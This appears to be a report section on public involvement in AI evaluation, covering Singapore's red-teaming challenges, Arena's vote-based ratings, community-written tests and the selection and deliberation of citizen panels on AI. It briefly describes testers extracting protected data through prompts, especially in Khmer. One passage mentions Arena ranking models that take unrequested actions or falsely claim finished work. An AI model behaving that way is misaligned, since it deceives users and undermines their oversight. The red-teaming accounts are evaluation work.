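Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used public red teaming to look for stereotypes that Western testers might miss. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The experts first met in workshops to decide which prejudices mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group chose caste, the South Koreans added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese added prejudice against the young. The experts then tested four models in Singapore in November 2024, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online the following month.

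Testers had to behave like ordinary users and could not use hacking techniques. They earned three points for getting a biased answer with one prompt, two points with two prompts and one point with three, plus bonuses for variety. The models often assigned housework and childcare to women and business to men. They described people from capital cities and richer regions more favourably, and one story matched each character's crime to an ethnic stereotype. Testers found flattering generalisations particularly easy to draw out. For example, a model that might refuse to name the poorest or ugliest group would sometimes name the richest or prettiest.

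At the event in Singapore, annotators upheld 408 of the 829 complaints about English answers (49%) and 927 of the 1,380 about answers in regional languages (67%). IMDA considers this a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it warns that other differences could have affected the result. The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often the models gave biased answers. Staff linked to IMDA marked the English answers, while one annotator from each country marked the rest. Much of the gap could have come from stricter marking in English, or from testers being better at spotting bias in their own language.

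Some of the accepted complaints are debatable. In one, a model answering in Vietnamese listed reasons why people might think women unsuited to leadership. The tester thought the model was justifying the prejudice, but another reader might think it was only explaining it. IMDA gave annotators a guide and half a day of training, which can make their decisions more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they were correct.

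IMDA avoided that problem in its next exercise by giving each task a definite answer. In January 2026, over 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. A tester succeeded by obtaining a hidden code, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports, as its first observations, that simple methods could defeat weak protections and that applications sometimes refused a request and later granted the same one. That inconsistency helps attackers because they can repeat a refused request.

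The applications also tended to leak data faster in languages they were not tuned for. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) attributes this to inadequate training in regional languages. In IMDA's most striking example, extracting data from one application took over an hour and 58 techniques in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This single comparison doesn't show how large the difference usually is. IMDA promised a full report later in 2026.

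Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises find harms that a developer's own categories leave out. The Singapore results support this, since few American companies would have thought to test for stereotypes about different Chinese cities. But the 54 people who attended in person were experts whom the institutes had helped to choose, so although they brought local knowledge, they were not a cross-section of the public.

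### The Arena's voting system

Millions of people have tested models by choosing which of two answers they like better. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site uses the votes to rate each model.

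If model A has rating RA and model B has rating RB, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

Suppose A is 100 points ahead. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The chance is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 20 points gives about 53%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the gap matters, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change these chances.

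Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that Arena calculates its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can have comparable ratings without ever meeting. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time. This prediction holds only if preferences are consistent. A model that writes excellent code but dull stories might beat one rival and lose to another mainly because of what users happened to ask, and a single rating doesn't show this difference.

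Arena's ratings measure what its users prefer, which is useful to a company that wants to know whether people will enjoy its product. But voters may not know the correct answer to their own question, and some will vote for a wrong answer that is stated confidently. A 100-point lead is therefore weak evidence that a model is more accurate and no evidence that it is safer.

### How companies could exploit the votes

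In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on Arena, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it released. Even if the votes were honest, users could have learned little from them about the model they could download.

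Later that month, Singh and colleagues published an analysis of 2 million Arena comparisons. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 between January and March. Companies could see how each variant performed and publish only the best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and enters its own models on Arena, so they had an interest in the dispute and direct experience of the system.

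Choosing the best of many scores raises the rating even if all the variants are equally good. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error margins overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it also means that a difference of several places in the ranking can be noise.

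The two sides disagreed more sharply about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52% of votes. Nobody outside the companies knows how much Meta gained, because the scores of its private variants are not public.

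New votes remove the part of a high score that came from luck, but not the advantage of choosing, from variants that really differ, the one that Arena's users like best. LMArena's operators think this benefits everyone. According to The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps companies give people what they prefer, "that's a positive thing." This is reasonable when users prefer clear and helpful answers, but less reassuring when they prefer flattery or when the improvement appears only on the kinds of request that people type into Arena.

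Singh and colleagues found some evidence that training on Arena data improves a model narrowly. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain in real votes. It does suggest that companies with more Arena data, such as Google and OpenAI, which each received about a fifth of it, can prepare better for that style of question.

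Another part of the argument was mostly about definitions. LMArena complained that the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. The researchers counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, and the two groups together come close to LMArena's figure.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, shows which of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations the company has followed.

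| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted; the company that made the model gets the results privately |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire models evenly across open and closed types | No such rule |
| Show users the models whose ratings are least certain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with more for new and leading ones |
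| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena has also made it harder to repeat the Llama 4 episode. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs, and labels early scores "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the score. These rules deal well with mismatches between tested and released models, but a company can still try many variants privately and release the one voters prefer.

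Arena now also has a commercial interest in its relationship with the companies it ranks, because its customers include AI developers, who care where they rank. Its paid evaluation service reached annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*), and by October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (IT之家, 2026, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*). Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the private tests.

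Arena recently began ranking models on alignment as well as preference. IT之家 reports that the new ranking covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a job when it hasn't. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. People using models for real work are well placed to notice some of these failures. But a user who believes a false claim that the job is done will not report it, so the models that deceive users most successfully could rank higher than they should.

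### Tests written by communities

Arena's users decide what to ask, but not what counts as a good answer for everyone else. Community groups and local experts can set that standard by writing their own tests. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that brings public input into AI development, runs Weval, an open platform for such tests. The project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* gives examples of people whose needs existing benchmarks miss, including activists in Taiwan who want neutral summaries of policy, and support networks in Mexico that need to know whether a model can counsel victims of domestic violence in Spanish.

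One test on the Weval platform began with a concern that Sri Lankans were getting election information from chatbots whose American developers paid little attention to the country. Before the 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with a local organisation, Factum, and grassroots groups to write practical questions that voters might ask. A Weval test, or "blueprint", contains the prompts, a rubric listing what a good answer should include, and a procedure for checking the test. Weval sends the same prompts to several models, marks each answer against the rubric, and publishes the results so readers can compare the models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports as its main finding that most models gave generic and irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt explained the local situation.

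Suppose a voter asks which documents she can show at the polling station, and the rubric has four criteria. The answer should be about Sri Lanka, name the accepted documents, explain what to do if she has none, and contain no invented deadline. A generic answer, such as advice to contact the election authority, meets only the last criterion and scores 25%. A detailed answer that meets the first three but includes an invented deadline scores 75%. The published score is the average over all the questions.

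The people who write the rubric strongly influence that score by deciding how much each mistake matters. If they counted a false deadline three times as much as any other criterion, the same two answers would each score 50%. A local election official might well prefer that weighting, because a voter who believes a false deadline may stay at home.

Weval's tests draw on different groups of people. Twenty medical professionals reviewed questions in three languages for a test of health advice for mothers in India. Doctors are the right people to judge whether advice is safe, but they may not know which answers a patient will understand or can afford to follow. For a test of political bias in the United States, the Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives, who produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria. More than 70% agreed across political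 groups on what counts as bias. That gives the rubric a much better claim to fairness than one written by a few researchers, but a model could meet all the majority's criteria and still seem biased to many of the people who disagreed.

Weval uses language models to mark the answers, because people would take far too long to mark every answer from every model each time a new one appears. The Collective Intelligence Project has itself warned that individual AI judges are fragile and prone to bias, and it recommends using several different models and checking them against evidence. It also notes that small changes in wording or settings can change a score substantially.

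The obvious check is to have people mark a sample without seeing the AI judge's marks. A high rate of agreement isn't enough, because the judge can still miss most of the failures. Suppose people decide that the answers meet 80 of 100 criteria, while the judge marks 90 as met and matches the people's marks on 84. The judge has then found only 7 of the 20 failures that people found, and a model with a true score of 80% gets 90%. The organisers should therefore publish how many failures the judge missed in each language, and how often two people disagree on the same answers.

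Samiksha, a related project in India, used people as judges instead of an AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays people across India for small data tasks, collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations. The workers judged answers on health, farming, education and law. Using people avoids the errors of an AI judge, but they have to repeat the work for each new model.

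The Collective Intelligence Project says its evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025, but it gives no example of a model that changed as a result. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners, and Google's charitable arm among its funders. Since the rubrics come largely from outside groups, these ties are less worrying than if the companies had written the tests, but each published test should still list its funders.

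### What each number can support

| | Public red teaming | Arena votes | Community-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether people can make a system fail in a particular way | Which answers users prefer | How well answers meet stated criteria |
| Who takes part | Volunteers or invited experts | Anyone who visits the site | Local groups, professionals and sometimes a politically mixed group |
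| What the number can support | "This failure exists, and these people found it in this time" | "Users of this site prefer A to B" | "A meets more of these criteria than B" |
| What it can't support | How often the failure happens in normal use | That A is more truthful or safer | That the criteria are the right ones, or that A will do well elsewhere |

A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn little from Arena ratings and more from a test that its own nurses and patients helped write. A developer looking for unforeseen problems would do better with red teaming, because a rubric can only cover the problems its writers expected.

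Organisers can also turn the failures that public testers find into fixed tests. IMDA gave the most points for single-prompt failures partly because these are easier to convert, and it plans to build benchmarks from the results. A developer can then check whether a repair worked, and others can check whether the failure returns in the next model, as long as the organisers keep some of the prompts private.

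None of these groups represents the public as a whole. DEF CON attracted people who enjoy breaking software, and Arena attracts people interested enough in AI to compare models in their spare time. Who volunteers matters little for finding faults, since a leaked password is a problem regardless of who finds it. It matters much more for deciding which faults people should tolerate, because volunteers may see the risks and benefits of AI very differently from other people.

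## How members of a citizen panel are selected

Organisers of citizen panels use sortition, or selection by lottery, to avoid filling the seats with enthusiasts. Ideally, every resident would have the same chance of a seat and everyone chosen would take part. Most people decline, so organisers hold two lotteries, one to decide whom to invite and another to fill the seats from those who accept. Because the people who accept rarely resemble the population, organisers also set quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers of members from each group.

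### Invitations and response rates

Organisers first decide whose views the panel should reflect, then look for a list of those people. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, point out that even official registers can miss immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. Anyone missing from the list cannot be selected, however fair the later steps are.

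In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers of a national assembly first drew municipalities by lot and then drew residents from them. Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works* explains that they added another municipality whenever the invitations would have reached more than 2% of a municipality's residents. Otherwise, one family or circle of friends might have represented a whole state. They planned 5,333 invitations for 160 seats and expected 3% of people to accept, which would have given them just enough volunteers to fill the seats, with no surplus to select from.

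| Panel | Invited | Volunteered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 16,200 | 1,170 | 7.2% |
| Assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 7,000 | 177 | 2.5% |
| UK assembly on Brexit, 2017 | 5,000 | 1,155 | 23% |

The Brexit assembly's acceptance rate was unusual. Spada and Peixoto report a median rate of 4% among 343 cases in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and nine in ten of those cases were below 11%. The rates are not always comparable. For example, 2,742 people first told the Brexit organisers they were interested in principle, and counting them as acceptances would give a rate of 55%.

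### Why volunteers differ from other people

In *Explaining non-participation*, Jacquet (2017) identified six reasons people decline to join a panel, which Spada and Peixoto summarise: they are absorbed in their private lives, doubt their political abilities, dislike public meetings, can't make the dates, feel alienated from politics, or expect the panel to change nothing. Some of these reasons are probably linked to people's opinions. Someone who thinks politicians ignore people like her may also doubt that a government will regulate AI well. Sending more invitations won't get her view represented on the panel if people like her keep declining.

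The easiest differences to see between a panel and the population are in education and class. Lisbon's assembly did not adjust its selection for either, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education. Other differences are harder to see. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) found that people who joined an Austrian assembly differed from the population in how much control they felt over their own lives. Organisers don't usually set a quota for this sense of control.

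Organisers can send more invitations to people who are likely to decline. Organisers of the Belgian panel sent half of their invitations to people who were less well off, according to Missions Publiques. They also paid each member €320, arranged child care and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away. Payment may affect who comes as well as how many. Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, found that money mattered most to members who were unemployed or less interested in politics, though the assembly he studied was unusual.

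### Quotas and unequal chances

Suppose organisers invite 2,500 people, half of them with degrees, and 100 volunteer, 80 with degrees and 20 without. If the organisers drew a panel of 10 and gave every volunteer the same chance, it would have eight graduates on average. To get five of each, they must give each graduate a 5/80 chance, or 6.25%, and each non-graduate a 5/20 chance, or 25%. No method of drawing the panel can meet this quota and give all the volunteers the same chance.

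Giving volunteers from different groups unequal chances of selection makes up for the groups' different response rates. The organisers invited 1,250 people from each group and seated five from each, so an invited person from any group had a 0.4% chance of joining the panel. But the quota can't ensure that the five non-graduates are typical of the 1,230 invited non-graduates who didn't volunteer.

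### Why overlapping quotas are difficult

Suppose the organisers also want five members under 40 and five aged 40 or over, and the same 100 volunteers divide as follows.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 38 | 42 |
| No degree | 1 | 19 |

If the panel leaves out the one young person without a degree, all five non-graduates must be older, so they fill all five seats for older people and none of the 42 older graduates can join. If the panel includes her, exactly one older graduate gets a seat. The chances of those 42 people therefore depend on hers. Even if she is on every possible panel, each of them has only a 1 in 42 chance (2.4%) of being selected.

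This small example allows about 18 billion different panels. In practice, organisers often set quotas in four to eight categories, such as age, region and education, each with several groups. Finding even one panel that meets every quota can be a hard computing problem. Older methods picked members one at a time and avoided anyone whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

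### Raising the lowest chances first

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, published a method that calculates the lottery before drawing anyone.

1. The program starts with a few panels that meet all the quotas.
2. It finds the fairest lottery over those panels.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would do most to make the lottery fairer, and adds it to the set.
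4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no further panel would help.
5. The organisers draw one panel from the finished lottery.

The program never has to list every possible panel, because fairness here depends only on each volunteer's chance of selection, and a lottery over relatively few panels can always produce the best achievable set of chances. LEXIMIN, the version that organisers adopted, defines the fairest lottery as the one that makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

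Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the Sortition Foundation's previous method, on data from ten real panels. Four of those panels show the range of results.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% or less | 5.1% |
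| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The improvement was smallest for MASS LBP, whose quotas ruled out relatively few panels. LEGACY gave the lowest chances of selection to volunteers who belonged to several overrepresented groups at once. Even if such people are more likely to volunteer, as the graduates in the example were, that doesn't justify chances this low. The least favoured volunteers typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance, and with response rates of 2–5%, nobody can be a hundred times as likely as the average person to volunteer.

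LEXIMIN also made it easier to hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to pick the three digits. Volunteers could check their chances of being selected by counting the panels they were on.

### Later selection methods

LEXIMIN's weakness is that it lets some chances rise as high as 100%. In the example, it puts the young non-graduate on every panel, because that is the only way to help the older graduates. A young graduate who falsely said she had no degree would then raise her own chance from about 11% to 100%. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a method called Goldilocks that limits both extremes. In its standard form it minimises

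highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

With Goldilocks, the same lie would raise her chance of selection to about 46%. On real data, Baharav and Flanigan found that the method usually came close to the best possible result, both in limiting the highest chance of selection and in raising the lowest.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes another method, MaxEntropy, which makes every valid panel equally likely, as if the organisers kept drawing names at random until a draw met all the quotas. The table applies these methods to the example, along with Minimax, which only keeps the highest chance of selection for any person low.

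| Method | Chance of the young non-graduate | Average chance of an older graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 25% | 0.6% |
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 2.4% |
| Goldilocks | 65% | 1.5% |
| MaxEntropy | 67% | 1.6% |

MaxEntropy tends to be less fair to individuals. Across 47 real selection problems, the lowest chance of selection for any individual averaged 3.4%, against 8.0% with LEXIMIN. However, MaxEntropy draws from a wider variety of panels, which matters for a panel on AI if the organisers forget a category that turns out to be important. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by removing one quota category at a time, such as age, and checking how often the panels met the missing quota by luck. The standard versions of LEXIMIN and Goldilocks use few panels, and in many cases none of those panels met it. A combined method keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances while spreading the lottery over more panels,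 but the program finished within its time limit on only 48 of 86 real problems.

### Replacing people who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. One citizens' jury in England recruited 34 people, of whom 30 took part and 28 voted on the last day, according to Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?*. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with the least education or insecure housing dropped out more often. Many organisers therefore keep alternates ready, but they must choose them before knowing who will be missing.

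Assos and colleagues use past dropout rates to choose the alternates most likely to restore the quotas. In tests, this worked better than organisers' usual rules of thumb and needed fewer alternates. But past rates may be a poor guide if a storm keeps many people away at once, and the method ignores whether volunteers have similar chances of selection. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, address both problems by choosing a panel that should stay balanced after people drop out, with limits on each person's chance of selection. They found that planning for too much error in the dropout estimates tended to give worse results than planning for too little.

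### The 40 members in French-speaking Switzerland

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how members were selected for the Swiss assembly, which met in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over. Of these people, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 of those said they could attend all four days. The organisers then drew names at random, weighting the chances to bring the group close to targets for age, sex, education and politics. They replaced anyone who declined with another random draw.

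| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political left (0–3 out of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| On the political right (8–10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighting clearly favoured volunteers without university-level education, 28% of whom got a seat, compared with about 17% of those with it. It had less effect on political balance, and the panel leaned slightly further left than the volunteers, although the difference was only one or two people. The panel had 19 women and 21 men, and each of four age groups had between 20% and 30% of the seats.

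Jura, a small canton, had 20% of the seats, almost as many as Vaud, the region's largest. The EPFL AI Center says a few refusals and replacements can shift the cantonal shares in such a small group. That could explain a gap of two or three seats, but probably not one this large. The members also voted regularly and mostly had secure finances, so the panel may have heard little from people who avoid politics or struggle to pay their bills.

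### Balancing a panel by attitude to AI or use of it

The Swiss organisers had asked survey respondents about their attitudes to AI and their use of it, but did not list either among their selection criteria. Of the respondents, 37% felt positive about AI, 30% neutral and 31% negative, while 13% had used no AI tool in the past year. A panel with the same proportions would have had about 15 positive, 12 neutral and 12 negative members, and about five of its members would have been non-users.

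Attitude is the more important of the two for a panel judging which uses of AI are acceptable. If 30 of the 40 members were already enthusiastic about AI, critics could dismiss the panel's conclusions regardless of how the discussions went. Spada and Peixoto cite experimental evidence that even a small loss of representativeness makes a panel much less legitimate in citizens' eyes. Demographic quotas may not prevent such an imbalance. Before the Belgian panel began, its members already rated their agreement that AI has many useful applications at an average of 4.9 out of 5. Most Belgians may agree, but a panel with almost no doubters was unlikely to examine that belief closely.

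However, organisers cannot verify a volunteer's stated attitude as they can her age, and someone who wants a seat may guess which answer the panel needs more of. Organisers also need a reliable estimate of how common each attitude is in the whole population. The Swiss survey would have been a weak basis for one, because only about 10% of those invited answered, and the EPFL AI Center thinks the technical subject put off some people who knew little about AI.

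People's use of AI is easier to ask about than their attitude to it, but less relevant. A daily user may want strict rules, and someone rejected for a job by an automated system may never have used a chatbot. A sensible compromise is to set a loose quota for attitude where a good population survey exists, reserve a few seats for non-users, and publish the panel's mix either way.

Some people affected by AI are outside the population from which a panel is drawn. The Swiss panel asked for special attention to young people, but nobody under 16 could join. It also proposed a federal AI office, which would serve the German- and Italian-speaking regions that the lottery did not cover. Workers abroad who label data for AI companies would not appear on any Swiss list. Organisers can invite such people to give evidence, or hold a separate panel for them. Spada and Peixoto describe a global assembly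 that used satellite images to distribute invitations at random, so it did not have to rely on national registers.

### The AI penalty

Using AI to run the discussion can also put off sceptics. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to people, then asked how interested the respondent would be in joining.

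Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that respondents were less interested in AI-run discussions, by 0.30 points against an overall average of 3.95, and expected them to be of lower quality. This "AI penalty" is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest, but it depended strongly on people's views of AI. Respondents who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no penalty. An AI-run panel would therefore tend to lose AI sceptics at the invitation stage, which is especially damaging if the panel is also about AI.

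The study measured stated interest in a hypothetical event, and only in Germany. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that other research found people more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation, perhaps because those people had tried it. But people usually have to decide whether to volunteer before trying it. The Swiss panel avoided the problem by deliberating without AI.

### What 40 people can represent

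The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members. Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy, and organisers draw 40 people at random and none refuse. The standard error, calculated as for a test score, would be about 7.7 points, so in 95% of draws, initial support on the panel would be between about 45% and 75%. About one panel in eight would start without a majority for the policy. Narrowing the margin from 15 points to 5 would take more than 370 people, and a panel of that size still wouldn't correct for the missing views of people who refuse to come.

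Even a perfect lottery can easily miss small groups. A panel of 40 has a 1.5% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population, but a 45% chance for a group that makes up 2%. A quota can guarantee the smaller group a seat, but one member can't show the range of opinion within it. Including people with every combination of characteristics is even harder. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel would need at least 1,250 members to cover every combination of five age groups, five income groups, five education levels, five regions and two genders.

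These calculations apply to the members' opinions when they arrive. Once they start talking, one persuasive member can sway the whole group, so a second panel drawn the same way might reach a different conclusion. Estimating what the whole population would conclude after the same discussion would take several independent panels. Many handbooks recommend that a panel adopt only proposals with about 80% support, which leaves room for sampling error. But a high threshold doesn't help if the people who declined to take part would have disagreed for reasons that nobody on the panel raised.

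A panel of 40 can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, uncover objections that officials or developers had missed, and show which proposals survive discussion among people with different lives. If 30 of the 40 members support a proposal after four days, the panel can report that result, but it can't soundly claim that three-quarters of the public would support the proposal.

### Random selection, affected groups and organised interests

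Spada and Peixoto would prefer to use panels to include people whom existing institutions leave out, or to stop organised minorities from dominating a decision, instead of justifying panels by their representativeness. A lottery suits the second purpose well because neither an AI company nor a campaign group can fill the panel with its supporters.

Organised stakeholders, such as companies, unions and charities, usually know the subject better and can speak for their members. But the best-funded ones can attend every meeting, and people with no organisation to represent them go unheard. Organised stakeholders are more useful to a panel as witnesses whom members can question than as voting members.

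Recruiting affected people makes most sense when an AI system strongly affects a small group. Suppose a government wants to use AI to check claims for a benefit that 3% of adults receive. A random panel of 40 adults would have about one claimant on average, and a 30% chance of having none. A panel drawn by lot from claimants would know much more about what a wrongly stopped payment does to a household. Its members couldn't say how much error or expense other taxpayers would accept, so the government might need to ask both groups.

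## How a panel deliberates and how its views are measured

Members of a citizens' assembly usually write proposals together, so they can produce ideas the organisers never thought of. Participants in a Deliberative Poll each answer the same survey before and after the discussion, so the organisers can measure how much opinions changed.

### Four days at a Swiss university

The assembly for French-speaking Switzerland met over two weekends in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in deliberation and selection by lot, designed and ran the process.

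On the first day, the 40 members talked in small groups about why they had come and how they used AI. They also agreed on rules for the discussion, including balanced speaking time and confidentiality. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, then explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's control over its own digital systems.

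The second day began with an exercise about unequal speaking time. Members then heard and questioned experts, including Salathé again and Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes technical knowledge in Swiss politics. The members wrote down what they had learned, drafted issues they thought important and voted on their preferences. By the end of the first weekend, they had eight clusters of issues.

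Two weeks later, they cut the eight issues to five by merging related ones and dropping one as a separate theme. Five working groups each took one issue and wrote one or two objectives for it. On the last day, members drafted proposals for politicians and for society at large, debated them together and settled some choices by vote. They watched the edits on a large screen, so they could object if one altered their meaning.

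The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although its English translation numbers only 19. They include a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards. In their opening message, members also asked that everyone remain free not to use AI.

In an exit survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average and their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4. Members also said they now saw AI more favourably. There was no control group, so the survey can't show how much of that change came from the assembly.

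### Who controlled the agenda, the evidence and the wording

| | What the organisers decided | What the members decided |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The subject, the timetable and the steps | The five issues and their objectives |
| Evidence | The speakers | What to ask them and which lessons to record |
| Wording | The format of the proposals | The final French text, which they approved |

Members had the most control over the wording and the least over the evidence. Their main expert worked for the organiser, and his introduction covered open models and Swiss AI projects. The assembly later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL itself and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped build.

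Nothing suggests that Salathé lobbied for this, and the members may well have reached the idea without him. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while only 10% trusted technology companies. But an institution that could receive money from a panel's proposals should not also supply its main expert. A speaker who wanted to spend the money on something else would have helped members test the idea better.

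### The Deliberative Poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s. Organisers have since run more than 150 of them in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* A typical one has six steps:

1. Organisers survey a random sample of people about a fixed list of proposals.
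2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group drafts questions for experts.
4. Experts with competing views answer the questions in front of everyone. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate.
5. Each participant answers the original survey again.
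6. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the event.

Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 41% to 44% among the controls. The estimated effect of the deliberation is

(52 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 9 percentage points

The controls may have moved 3 points because of something in the news, or because the first survey made them think about the subject. Subtracting their change removes such influences, provided that participants would have changed by the same amount if they had stayed at home. This assumption is reasonable if a lottery decided who took part, but weaker if the controls turned down an invitation, since they may care less about the subject and pay less attention to news about it.

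The 9 points are the effect of the whole event, so they don't show whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants changed people's minds. To separate these effects, organisers would need extra groups, such as one that read the briefing but never met.

### The deliberation on Colorado's AI Act

In October 2025, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford held a Deliberative Poll on proposals in Colorado's AI Act. The Act covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, but not generative AI such as chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use these systems.

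The summary does not include figures for shifts in opinion or results for the controls. But the sample sizes give a rough idea of how large an effect would have to be to distinguish it from chance. If the national groups had produced the 9-point effect in the example, and the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.5, the standard error would be about 4.6 points and the 95% interval would run from roughly 0 to 18 points. With the smaller Colorado groups, the standard error would be about 9 points, so only an effect of about 18 points or more would be clearly different from zero.

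The Colorado sample matters most to that state's legislators, but it is so small that it can detect only a very large change. The national sample is more informative about opinion in general but can't show whether Coloradans see the law differently.

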